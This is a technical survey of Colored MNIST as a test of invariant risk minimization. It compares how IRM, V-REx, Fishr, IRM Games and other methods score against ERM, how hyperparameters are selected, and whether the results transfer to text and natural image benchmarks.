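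Real networks have to learn to read the digits and don't always reach the objective's minimum, so we shouldn't expect them to match the two-bit model exactly. To get closer to it, Kamath and colleagues built a network with separate branches for the gray digit and the color. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible with this network, and clearest when they also swapped the two features' roles, so that color had the stable link to the label and the digit's shape had the changing one. The failure was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

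This is weaker evidence against IRMv1 than the calculation alone suggests. But a method meant to protect against changes in color should at least beat ERM when they occur, and IRMv1 did not beat it here.

### Other reasons for color to match the label

The color in Colored MNIST is an effect of the label. Ahuja and colleagues point out that many real datasets aren't like this. When people label photographs, the label depends on the picture, and the background isn't an effect of the label. They therefore compared ERM and IRM on the original task and three variants:

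| Version | Why color and label are linked | ERM compared with IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The way images are selected | Similar, no clear winner |
| Confounded | A hidden variable affects both color and label | IRM much better |
| Anti-causal (the original) | The label affects the color | IRM much better |
| Hybrid | Both a hidden variable and an effect of the label | IRM much better |

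In the last three versions, ERM does poorly no matter how much data it is trained on. The covariate-shift version is the noise-free variant described earlier. Covariate shift means the mix of images changes between environments but the probability of each label, given the whole image, doesn't. A representation that keeps the entire image is therefore invariant, so the IRM objective doesn't favor discarding color. With unlimited data, ERM and IRM learn the same predictor.

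However, the causal direction matters less than the table suggests. In the noise-free setting of Choe and colleagues, color is an effect of the label, as in the original task. But the label is always the digit's true class, so the dataset has the same combinations of digit, color and label, in the same proportions, as the covariate-shift version, and no method could tell the two apart. ERM's accuracy was about the same, at 92.7 and 91.8 percent, and IRM had no clear advantage in either case. IRM's advantage comes from color containing information about the label that shape doesn't, which the original recipe creates with label noise.

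Ahuja and colleagues also studied how many examples IRM needs. They allow a penalty of up to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, since the penalty is never exactly zero on real samples. For certain linear and polynomial models with confounded or anti-causal features, they prove that IRM's predictor is within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal one, and that the number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples.

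Like the theorem in the IRM paper, the proof requires more environments as the problem grows, so it doesn't cover Colored MNIST either.

### Several datasets with one name

Even with the original numbers, different research groups report different scores. The table gives test accuracy in percent at $p = 0.9$.

| Experiment | ERM | IRM | Grayscale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 17.1 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
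| Creager and colleagues | 13.8 | 65.5 | 72.6 |
| Choe and colleagues | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| DomainBed, test-environment selection | 30.0 | 65.2 | not reported |

IRM's scores differ by at most about two and a half points. ERM's scores vary much more, probably because they depend on how much each network memorizes and on how the researchers chose its settings. A paper that reports only the improvement over ERM can therefore make the same method look 15 points better or worse. Choe and colleagues report two scores for IRMv1 with the original numbers, 67.6 percent in one experiment and 66.2 percent in another, so a later method that scores a point higher may not be better.

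Scores on versions with different numbers aren't comparable. The best expected accuracy for a model that ignores color is 75 percent with a label noise of 0.25, 90 percent with 0.1, and 100 percent without noise. Random guessing scores 50 percent with two classes and 10 percent with ten. IRMv1 scored higher on the noise-free version (91.0 percent) than on the original (67.6 percent), but ERM beat it on the noise-free version and scored only 19.6 percent on the original.

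## How have later methods fared on the task?

Several later methods have scored higher than IRM on Colored MNIST, but nearly always with hyperparameters chosen using the test environment. In the original setup, the best of them match the grayscale model's accuracy of 73.0 percent. In DomainBed's version, accuracy on the reversed colors is lower, and every method falls to about 10 percent when hyperparameters are chosen using only training data.

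### Penalties on other quantities

Most later methods, like IRMv1, add a penalty multiplied by λ to an ordinary loss, but they differ in what has to match across the training environments.

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), from Krueger and colleagues, penalizes differences in average loss between training environments. With two environments, the penalty is the squared difference. In the two-bit model, the color rule with outputs of ±0.7 has a squared loss of 0.185 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.325 at $p = 0.2$, so its penalty is 0.0196. The shape rule's loss is 0.375 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The color rule's summed loss is 0.24 lower, so the shape rule has the lower penalized loss only once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 12.

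V-REx also avoids the extra solutions that can mislead IRMv1 when the labels are less noisy. Take rules of the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ again, with $a=1-2\theta$ for label noise $\theta$ and $b=1-2p$. The gap between the squared losses in two environments with values $b$ and $b'$ has the size

$$|w_2\,(1-a\,w_1)\,(b-b')|.$$

V-REx's penalty is zero only if $w_2=0$, so that the rule ignores color, or if $w_1=1/a$. Rules with $w_1=1/a$ always have a higher loss than the best shape rule. The rules that use both shape and color and pass IRMv1's check have $w_1=1/(2a)$, so V-REx penalizes them.

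Pareto IRM (2022) uses both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) describes it as treating these penalties and the ordinary loss as three separate objectives. The method looks for a network where none of them can improve without making another worse.

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), from Koyama and Yamaguchi, computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights in each environment and penalizes the squared distance between these gradients. For the color rule with outputs of ±0.7, lowering the loss would require scaling the outputs up in one environment and down in the other, so the gradients differ even though their average is zero.

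Fishr matches the variance of the gradients instead of their average. For each weight in the network, it measures how much the gradient varies from image to image within an environment, then penalizes differences in these variances between environments. *Fishr*, the paper that introduced the method, shows how this relates to V-REx. For the constant term in the network's last layer, an image's gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. The average of its square is the mean squared error, so matching it amounts to V-REx with a different loss. The other weights in the last layer add similar comparisons, each weighting images by the strength of one feature. For example, if a feature is on for red images and off for the rest, Fishr compares the errors on red images across environments.

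A color rule that is always 85 percent confident has a mean squared error of 0.0925 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.1625 at $p = 0.2$, while a shape rule with 75 percent confidence has an error of 0.1875 at both values of $p$. Trained networks showed the same pattern. Their losses in the two training environments differed by about 0.1 for ERM and 0.002 for Fishr (squared gaps of 0.01 and 0.0000038).

### A game between environments

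*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* drops the penalty. Each training environment gets its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of the classifiers' scores. Training updates the classifiers in turn, changing each one to lower the loss on its own environment's images while the others stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, changing only one environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's loss.

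*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* proves that, for a broad class of classifiers, the averages of the environments' classifiers at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. The main step is to show that the average at equilibrium must be the best classifier for each environment. If some classifier $w'$ did better in environment 1 than the average, environment 1 could replace its own classifier with $2w'-w^2$, where $w^2$ is environment 2's classifier, and the average would become $w'$.

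The paper has two versions of the method. One gives the classifiers the raw image, and the other also trains a shared representation. The paper also proves that raw images are enough if an invariant predictor exists for some representation that loses no information about the image. No such predictor exists on Colored MNIST, because a representation that loses no information keeps the color, and the best prediction for a red high digit is then "high" with probability 0.96 in one environment and 0.92 in the other. The average of the classifiers' predictions can't equal both, so the raw-image game has no equilibrium if the classifiers are flexible enough.

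If each environment responded perfectly on its turn, the average would alternate between the two environments' own best predictors, which both predict from color. So the theory doesn't explain how the raw-image version could learn to predict without using color.

In practice, training did oscillate. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which uses pictures of clothing, the ensemble's training accuracy alternated between about 88 and 75 percent. The ensemble relied heavily on color when accuracy was high and much less when it was low. The researchers therefore stopped training when, after at least one pass through the data, training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule doesn't require test data, but someone has to know that the state with lower training accuracy is the better one.

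### Doing without environment labels

Two approaches don't need environment labels. One, by Creager and colleagues, infers the environments from the pooled data. It trains a reference model with ERM, looks for the split of the images on which this model most violates invariance, and then trains on the resulting groups.

The two-bit model suggests why this can work on Colored MNIST. The reference model follows color, so the most damaging division puts the images whose color matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. These groups behave like environments with $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The color rule's IRMv1 penalty rises from 0.0098 to about 1.5, while shape still predicts the label 75 percent of the time in both groups. If the reference model followed shape instead, the procedure would divide the images by whether the digit matches the label and make shape look unreliable. The method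 therefore depends on ERM producing a reference model that follows color.

*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which penalizes the squared size of the network's outputs and uses no environments. In the two-bit model, this penalty shrinks the outputs but can't change their signs, so the best predictor still follows color. Any improvement on this task has to come from how a real network learns.

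### Scores in the original setup

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for the test environment. Every method except those in the last two rows is a network trained on the colored images.

| Method | Reported in | Training | Test | Uses environment labels | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | *Fishr* | 86.4 | 14.0 ± 0.7 | No | IRM's settings |
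| IRM | *Fishr* | 71.0 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | Yes | Original search, which used the test environment |
| V-REx | *Fishr* | 71.7 | 67.2 ± 1.5 | Yes | IRM's settings |
| Fishr, last layer only | *Fishr* | 71.0 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | Yes | IRM's settings |
| Fishr, all layers | *Fishr* | 69.6 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | Yes | IRM's settings |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | *Fishr* | 65.6 | 73.8 ± 1.0 | Yes | IRM's settings |
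| IRM, small batches | *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | 59.3 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | Yes | IRM's settings, mostly |
| IRM Games, raw images | *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | 63.4 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | Yes | Stopping threshold set by hand |
| IRM Games, learned representation | *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | 64.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | Yes | Stopping threshold set by hand |
| Grayscale model | Arjovsky and colleagues | 73.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 | No | Color removed by hand |
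| Best model that ignores color | Calculation | 75 | 75 | No | None |

The V-REx and Fishr experiments reuse the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues found for IRM, including the jump in the penalty weight at step 190. The newer methods therefore gain no advantage from extra tuning, but their scores still depend on the test environment because the original search used it.

#### Are differences of one or two points real?

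V-REx beats IRM by 1.6 points in this table. The standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8 are for single runs, and averages of ten runs vary about a third as much, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points between the two averages. V-REx's lead is about twice that, so it is probably real under these settings, but it is small. Fishr on all layers leads V-REx by 4.0 points, far more than chance would explain.

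Comparing scores from different papers is less reliable. IRM's scores range from 65.5 to 67.6 percent in the experiments compared earlier, and V-REx's 67.2 percent falls within that range.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* reports the one rerun that differs greatly from the others, in which IRM has a test accuracy of 62.8 percent with a standard deviation of 9.6. That rerun used the original network and penalty weight but batches of 256 images instead of 25,000. Small batches inflate the IRMv1 penalty, as explained earlier. In the two-bit model, the shape rule's squared derivative averages about 0.0007 in a batch of 256 by chance. Multiplied by the penalty weight of 91,257, this gives a penalty of about 67 per environment, compared with a loss of 0.375. A network that always outputs zero avoids this noise, so training moves toward it. The low training accuracy of 59.3 percent fits this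 explanation.

#### Scores that are too good

Fishr applied to all but the last layer scored 73.8 percent at test, slightly more than the grayscale model. But its training accuracy was only 65.6 percent, and a model that ignores color should do equally well in training and at test.

The network appears to use color in reverse for some digits, which would lower its accuracy in training, where color usually matches the label, and raise it at test, where color usually doesn't. The rise of 8.2 points is about 11 percent of the 75-point gap between a pure color rule's training and test scores, so the network predicts against the color for roughly one digit in nine. By the same calculation, it should score about 69 percent when color carries no information. In *Fishr*'s test on digits without color, it scored 70.0 percent.

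The 75 percent limit applies only to models that ignore color. A model that learned the exact reverse of the training color rule would score 90 percent at test and 15 percent in training. It would not be invariant, but it would rank first in a table that reports only test accuracy. The three versions of Fishr scored nearly the same on digits without color, between 70.0 and 70.2 percent, even though their test scores on colored digits range from 69.5 to 73.8 percent.

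#### Without label noise

*Fishr* also reports results for a version with no flipped labels, using the same settings. ERM scored 91.8 percent at test, IRM 82.2, V-REx 95.3, and the three versions of Fishr between 93.5 and 95.3. IRM did much worse here than on Choe and colleagues' noise-free version, where it scored 91.0 percent after training 20 times as long.

V-REx and Fishr may do better because they compare errors directly. A network that reads most digits by shape but guesses the unclear ones from color makes about twice as many wrong guesses at $p = 0.2$ as at $p = 0.1$, so its losses differ between the two settings. IRMv1's penalty can fail to detect this. In the two-bit model without label noise, a rule that weights digit and color equally has zero penalty, although its output is exactly zero whenever the two conflict. The shape rule is still better because it also has zero loss,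 but the penalty may not stop a network from approaching the equal-weight rule.

### Starting from an ERM-trained network

All the penalty methods in the first six rows of the table first train for 190 steps with almost no penalty, which produces a network close to an ERM-trained one. *Fishr* reports that once the penalty weight jumps, the losses in the two training environments move together, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises sharply.

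The ERM network got only 14.0 percent right on the reversed colors but 71.0 percent right on digits without color. It had therefore learned to read digits nearly as well as a grayscale model does, but color outweighed shape in its predictions. On the same colorless digits, IRM's network scored 66.1 percent and V-REx's scored 68.6 percent.

By the earlier formula, $\text{accuracy}=0.25+0.5a$, ERM's network recognizes the class of about 92 percent of digits and IRM's about 82 percent. These figures are rough because none of the networks saw colorless digits in training. They suggest that the penalty phase mostly changes how much the network relies on color, and that IRM's penalty also damages some of its ability to read digits. This also helps explain why a strong penalty from the first step is a bad idea, since the network would not yet have learned any digit reading for the penalty to uncover.

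But warm-up alone doesn't guarantee a good result. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* used a warm start of one pass through the data for all its methods, and its scores were among the lowest in the table.

### Lower scores on DomainBed

*Fishr* also compares 18 methods on DomainBed's version of the task. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, on the reversed colors ($p = 0.9$) and averaged over all three choices of test environment. The ± values are standard errors over three repetitions, not standard deviations over runs.

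| Method | What it matches or emphasizes | p = 0.9, test-environment selection | p = 0.9, training-environment selection | Average, test-environment selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 10.0 | 57.8 |
| IGA | Average gradients | 29.2 ± 0.5 | 9.8 | 58.0 |
| CORAL | Covariances of features | 31.1 ± 1.6 | 9.9 | 58.6 |
| Group DRO | The environment with the highest loss | 36.8 ± 2.8 | 10.0 | 61.1 |
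| MMD | Distributions of features | 50.6 ± 0.2 | 9.9 | 63.3 |
| V-REx | Losses | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 10.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | Best classifiers | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 10.2 | 67.7 |
| Fishr | Gradient variances | 58.9 ± 3.7 | 10.1 | 68.8 |
| Fishr with IGA | Gradient averages and variances | 66.3 ± 2.9 | 10.1 | 70.7 |

With training-environment selection, all methods score within half a point of each other. So none of the changes to the penalty helps a user who has only the training environments and chooses a model by accuracy.

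With test-environment selection, IRM, V-REx and Fishr are too close to rank, since each score is uncertain by three or four points. Even the combination of Fishr and IGA leads Fishr by only about one and a half times the uncertainty of the difference. MMD's 50.6 percent is what a network would score by giving every image the same answer, so it probably doesn't reflect any use of shape. CORAL compares features without using the labels, which *Fishr* gives as the reason it fails here.

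Adaptive risk minimization had the best average under training-environment selection, 56.2 percent, but it scored only 10.2 percent on the reversed colors, about the same as the other methods. Its average is higher because it reached 82.0 percent with $p = 0.1$ as the test environment, which is more than any model can reach without color. *Fishr* points out that the method in a sense uses information from the test environment, because it adapts to the test images before classifying them.

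#### What differs from the original setup

| | Original | DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers of 390 units | Small convolutional network |
| Image size | 14×14 | 28×28 |
| Images per environment in each step | 25,000 | 8 to 512 |
| Training steps | 501 | 5,000 |
| Random settings tried | 50 | 20 per method and test environment |
| Repetitions behind the average | 10 runs of one setting | 3 repetitions of the whole search |

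The differences in the last two rows probably affect the average. The original protocol finds one good setting and reruns it, while DomainBed repeats the search each time, so its average falls when none of a search's 20 settings is good. But the experiments in *Fishr* give strong evidence only for the batch size as a cause.

The evidence comes from experiments with a moving average, in which the researchers blended the current batch's gradient variances with values from earlier batches. This acts like a larger batch without the extra computation. They also tested a warm-up, a period of ordinary training before the penalty starts. The table gives accuracy on the reversed colors when models are selected using the test environment and both penalties are applied only to the last layer.

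| Penalty | Neither | Warm-up only | Warm-up and moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 29.3 | 31.8 | 50.0 |
| Fishr | 29.5 | 34.0 | 58.9 |

Without the moving average, Fishr and IGA do little better than ERM. With it, Fishr gains 25 points and IGA gains 18. V-REx improves less, from 55.2 to 59.9, perhaps because an average loss is easier to estimate from a small batch than the variances of many gradients.

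The size of the effect makes sense because the only evidence against relying on color is that 10 percent of the images in one environment and 20 percent in the other have a mismatched color. With 64 images from each, DomainBed's default, chance typically shifts this 10-point difference by about 6 points, so in many batches it is either nearly absent or too large. With 8 images, the typical shift is larger than the difference itself. With 25,000, the shift is about 0.3 points. A moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 5 percent cuts the shift at 64 images to about 1 point.

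Warm-up alone adds only 2.5 points for IGA and 4.5 for Fishr, and Fishr's score with warm-up is uncertain by 4.5 points. *Fishr* concludes that the warm-up doesn't seem critical. But the experiment didn't test the moving average without the warm-up, so it can't rule out that starting from an ERM-trained network matters little when the penalty is too noisy to work but a lot once it works.

No experiment here isolates the effect of the network or the image size, but IRM scored 65.2 percent in DomainBed's July 2020 preprint, which suggests that neither prevents a good score. IRM scores 58.5 percent in the table above, a figure that *Fishr* takes from the published DomainBed results. This drop of almost seven points between two versions of one benchmark is larger than most of the differences between the leading methods.

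### A 2025 result

Researchers still report results on Colored MNIST, usually as one of several datasets. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents closed-form moment alignment (CMA). CMA matches the average gradients of the last layer, as IGA can, and also the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. It saves time by computing both from formulas instead of estimating them.

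On DomainBed's version, with test-environment selection, Chen and colleagues report averages over the three test environments of 54.5 percent for ERM, 55.7 for CORAL, 62.0 for Fishr and 62.5 for CMA. CMA's 0.5-point lead over Fishr is smaller than the uncertainty of either score (0.9 and 1.7 points). They say they aim to show only that CMA matches existing methods, not that it surpasses them.

Fishr's 62.0 is almost seven points below the 68.8 that the original Fishr paper reports for the same benchmark and selection rule. If Fishr again scored about 73 percent in each of the two easy environments, its accuracy on the reversed colors would be about 40 percent, down from 58.9 percent in the original paper.

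The theory behind CMA covers little of this task. Chen and colleagues bound the error in a new environment by assuming that it is a mixture of the training environments. A mixture of environments with $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$ has a $p$ between these values, so the assumption rules out a test environment with $p = 0.9$. Of DomainBed's three cases, only the one that trains on 0.1 and 0.9 and tests on 0.2 satisfies the assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold in practice.

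In the two-bit model, CMA penalizes a pure color rule only through its gradient-matching half. In the last layer, the second derivative of an image's loss depends on the image's features and the network's confidence but not on the label. For a color rule that is always 85 percent confident, this derivative is $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ in both environments, so matching second derivatives doesn't penalize the rule. The average gradients differ because the rule is underconfident by 5 points in one environment and overconfident by 5 points in the other.

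The Fishr paper justifies its method partly by showing that gradient variances are a good approximation to these second derivatives. On Colored MNIST, the approximation detects a reliance on color that the exact second derivatives would miss, because the variances depend on the labels. For the same rule, the variances are 0.0925 and 0.1625, which average exactly 0.1275.

### Calibration and the trade-off with training accuracy

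Yoshida and Naganuma compared IRMv1, Pareto IRM, IRM Games, Bayesian IRM and IB-IRM. Bayesian IRM replaces a single best classifier with a distribution over classifiers. IB-IRM uses IRMv1's penalty and also penalizes the variance of the network's features, so that the network keeps less information about the image.

Yoshida and Naganuma found a clear trade-off between training and test accuracy across these methods on Colored MNIST. They take this as a sign that the variants failed to learn invariant features.

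Some loss of training accuracy is expected on Colored MNIST, because color predicts the training labels 85 percent of the time and shape only 75 percent. Even a perfect invariant model has to give up ten points. A larger loss would be evidence of a problem, and so would gaining few test points for each training point lost. A network that switched completely from color to shape would lose 10 points in training and gain 65 at test.

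More worryingly, they also observed that IRMv1's training and test accuracies were roughly mirror images of each other around 50 percent during training. This pattern would appear if the network stopped using color without using shape instead, since training accuracy would fall from 85 percent toward 50 while test accuracy rose from 10 toward 50. If the network had switched from color to shape, both accuracies would have ended up at 75 percent. The plot therefore looks more like a drift toward guessing than the success that Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

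Yoshida and Naganuma also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. They argue that an invariant network should have about the same calibration error in every environment, even if it is overconfident in all of them. IB-IRM had the most consistent calibration across environments. Other variants with similar test accuracy were less consistent, so they recommend against judging methods by test accuracy alone.

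A model can have equal calibration errors across the training environments and still rely on color. A rule that predicts from color alone with 85 percent confidence is right 90 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, so its calibration error is 0.05 in both. Yoshida and Naganuma exclude this case by assuming that networks are always overconfident, but the color rule is underconfident in one of the training environments. Its reliance on color shows up only in the test environment, where the calibration error is 0.75.

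## Does success on Colored MNIST carry over to other data?

A method that does well on Colored MNIST will probably also beat ERM on other datasets constructed the same way. On natural data, its advantage usually shrinks to a few points or disappears.

### The same recipe with other data

Choe and colleagues built a text version of Colored MNIST from 67,350 sentences in a standard sentiment dataset, each labeled positive or negative. They replaced the punctuation at the end of each sentence with a period or an exclamation mark, which took the place of green and red. The label noise and flip probabilities were the same as in the original task. Their simple model averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and ignored their order.

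On the reversed punctuation, ERM scored 30.4 percent, IRMv1 61.4 and a reference model trained without the added marks 61.5. The near-tie between the last two is partly luck, because the test set has only about 290 sentences, so one sentence changes a score by 0.3 points. But IRMv1's 31-point lead over ERM is far too large to be chance. The top two scores are low because this kind of model classifies only about 80 percent of the sentences correctly even with clean labels, and label noise reduces that to 65 percent.

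*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) made the task harder by using much deeper networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Its software, IRMBed, joins a small photograph from the CIFAR dataset to an MNIST digit. The photograph determines the label, so the digit is the spurious feature. One version has two training environments, in which the digit agrees with the label 99.9 and 80 percent of the time. Another version adds two more, at 95 and 90 percent. At test the digit agrees with the label 10 percent of the time. The label noise is 0.1, so a model that ignored the digit could reach 90 percent accuracy. The table gives test accuracy.

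| Method | ResNet-18, 2 environments | ResNet-18, 4 environments | ResNet-50, 2 environments | ResNet-50, 4 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 32.0 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| Risk extrapolation | 52.5 | 44.5 | 51.1 | 37.6 |
| IRM Games | 43.0 | 37.2 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Invariant rationalization | 75.8 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |

(The last row is the better of two versions of a method that trains one predictor with the environment label and one without it, and penalizes the gap between them.)

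Every method in the table beats ERM, as on Colored MNIST, but the size of the lead and the order of the methods don't carry over. IRMv1's lead over ERM ranges from 5 to 31 points. Risk extrapolation was slightly ahead of IRM on Colored MNIST but is 18 points behind it in the first column. Risk extrapolation is ahead again in the third column, although IRMv1's standard deviation there is 12.5 points.

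### From artificial to natural language

Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM in three steps, moving from a toy task to natural data, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021). They used natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

1. In the toy task, the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise implies the hypothesis if the letters match. An extra letter added to the hypothesis agrees with the noisy label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. At test it always disagrees, and the test labels have no noise.
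2. The second experiment uses real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and BERT, a pretrained language model. The shortcut is still artificial. A marker in front of the hypothesis matches the label 70 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other.
3. The third uses shortcuts that were already in the data. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone often gives the answer away, for instance because negations are common in contradictions. In MNLI, a similar dataset, pairs that share many words tend to be labeled as implications.

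The table gives results on test examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. The last row uses macro F1, which weights each class equally.

| Data | Shortcut | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | Added letter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SNLI | Added marker | 79.2 | 83.5 | 4.3 |
| SNLI | Hypothesis alone | 62.6 | 65.1 | 2.5 |
| MNLI | Shared words | 62.7 | 64.1 | 1.5 |

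Nearly all of IRM's advantage disappeared at the second step, while the shortcut was still artificial. One reason is that the shortcut hurt ERM much less. A network trained without markers scored 88.9 percent on the same test, so the marker lowered ERM's accuracy by about 10 points. The sentences predict the label about 90 percent of the time and the marker only 80 percent, so ERM mostly used the sentences. In Colored MNIST, label noise makes the stable feature less predictive than the shortcut. The punctuation test also added that noise, which probably explains why it produced a large gap on real sentences and the SNLI test did not, although the models were also very different.

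The other reason is that IRM closed a smaller share of the gap, recovering 4.3 of the 10 points, or 44 percent. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, it closed about 89 percent of the gap between ERM and the grayscale model.

With natural shortcuts, the remaining lead is hard to tell from noise. The standard deviations in the last row are 2.0 points for ERM and 3.9 for IRM, both larger than the lead. In the SNLI row, IRM gained 2.5 points where the shortcut misled but lost 6.0 where it helped and 1.8 on examples without a shortcut. The losses outweigh the gain unless misleading examples are common or errors on them are especially harmful. Human annotators also agreed less about the labels of the misleading examples, which lowered the best score either method could reach on them.

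### Photographs and drawings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ERM with eight specialized methods on five larger image datasets, with equal tuning for each. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations. The table gives test accuracy from the July 2020 version, with training-environment selection.

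| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| IRM | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 62.5 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 64.1 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average over the whole suite by more than one point under any of their selection rules. They attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the other methods might improve with similar care.

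Under test-environment selection, IRM averages 69.2 percent across the whole suite and ERM 68.9. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, which is synthetic. On the five datasets in the table, IRM averages 63.2 percent and ERM 65.3.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, explain the difference by separating two kinds of change between training and test data. Diversity shift means that the test data contain features absent from training, such as pencil strokes in PACS when a network trains only on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Correlation shift means that the same features occur in both but go with different labels. They measure it as

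$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the training and test distributions, $z$ is a feature that doesn't determine the label, and $\mathcal T$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in both.

In Colored MNIST, half the images are red in both the training and test data, so the square-root term is 0.5 for each color. The probability that the label is "high" given red falls from 0.85 in the pooled training data to 0.10 at test, a change of 0.75, and the probability of "low" rises by the same amount. The sum over both colors gives $\tfrac12\,(0.5\cdot1.5+0.5\cdot1.5)=0.75$, out of a maximum of 1. Diversity shift is zero because both colors occur in both the training and test data.

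Ye and colleagues used trained networks to estimate diversity shift and correlation shift, and found that most datasets show mainly one of the two. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) show mainly diversity shift. On these four, ERM averaged 70.5 percent accuracy, IRM 70.3 and the best of 15 alternatives 71.1. Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset, so Ye and colleagues recommend testing on both.

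#### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons mostly agree with the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on motion-sensor data, and none was significantly better than ERM in either of two settings. The most competitive one, ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM in one setting, which could be chance.

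*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran IB-ERM, which adds an information penalty to ERM. The published IB-ERM score on Terra Incognita was 56.4 percent, about ten points above the usual ERM score of 46.1. In the rerun, IB-ERM scored 50.3 and ERM 49.0, and on Office-Home IB-ERM scored 1.5 points lower than ERM. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) claims improvements over earlier methods of 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on Terra Incognita, but both are smaller than the 2.9-point difference between the two ERM scores on Terra Incognita.

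Better pretraining has changed the scores far more. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, reached 95.0 to 96.7 percent on PACS, versus 85.7 percent in the 2020 comparison. CLIP was probably trained on many sketches and cartoons, so these styles are hardly new to it. Better features wouldn't solve Colored MNIST, because poor digit recognition isn't the main problem there.

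### What other data may lack

Colored MNIST has five properties that are convenient for testing IRM, and real data may lack any of them:

- It has one spurious feature, which is known and present in every image. In the natural data of Dranker and colleagues, the SNLI shortcut was present in about 82 percent of the training examples and the MNLI shortcut in 52 percent. IRM did better as that share rose. On two outside test sets, whose biases probably differ from the ones the environments were built around, it did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.
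- The color link reverses completely at test, although no training environment hints at a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a third training environment to the task. When color agreed with the label 70 percent of the time there, the reversed environment remained much harder than the others. When it agreed only 20 percent of the time, most of the difference disappeared.
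- The stable feature predicts the label less well than the spurious one. In the SNLI test with markers it predicted the label better, and ERM lost only 10 points.
- Each example comes with an environment label, and the environments differ in exactly the right way. Hospitals and camera locations supply labels too, but the strength of a shortcut may hardly vary between them. For the natural shortcuts, Dranker and colleagues had to build environments themselves. They trained a model on the shortcut alone, sorted the examples by whether it was right, and mixed them so that the shortcut was right 70 and 90 percent of the time. This requires knowing the shortcut in advance.
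- Accuracy in training trades off against accuracy at test. In the two-bit model, each point gained in training by following color costs 6.5 points at test.

### Do real benchmarks show the trade-off?

On Colored MNIST, relying on color raises a model's accuracy on data like its training data but lowers its accuracy on shifted data. Most other datasets show the opposite pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on variants of standard image datasets, satellite images and other data, and found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also had higher accuracy on shifted data. If that were true everywhere, Colored MNIST would be an unusual case, and the best way to prepare a model for new conditions would be to improve its accuracy on data like its training data.

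However, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks don't test whether models avoid relying on spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are no longer positively correlated when these conditions hold. These benchmarks still show the correlation. If this argument is right, ERM does well on photographs partly because the test data lack harmful shortcuts.

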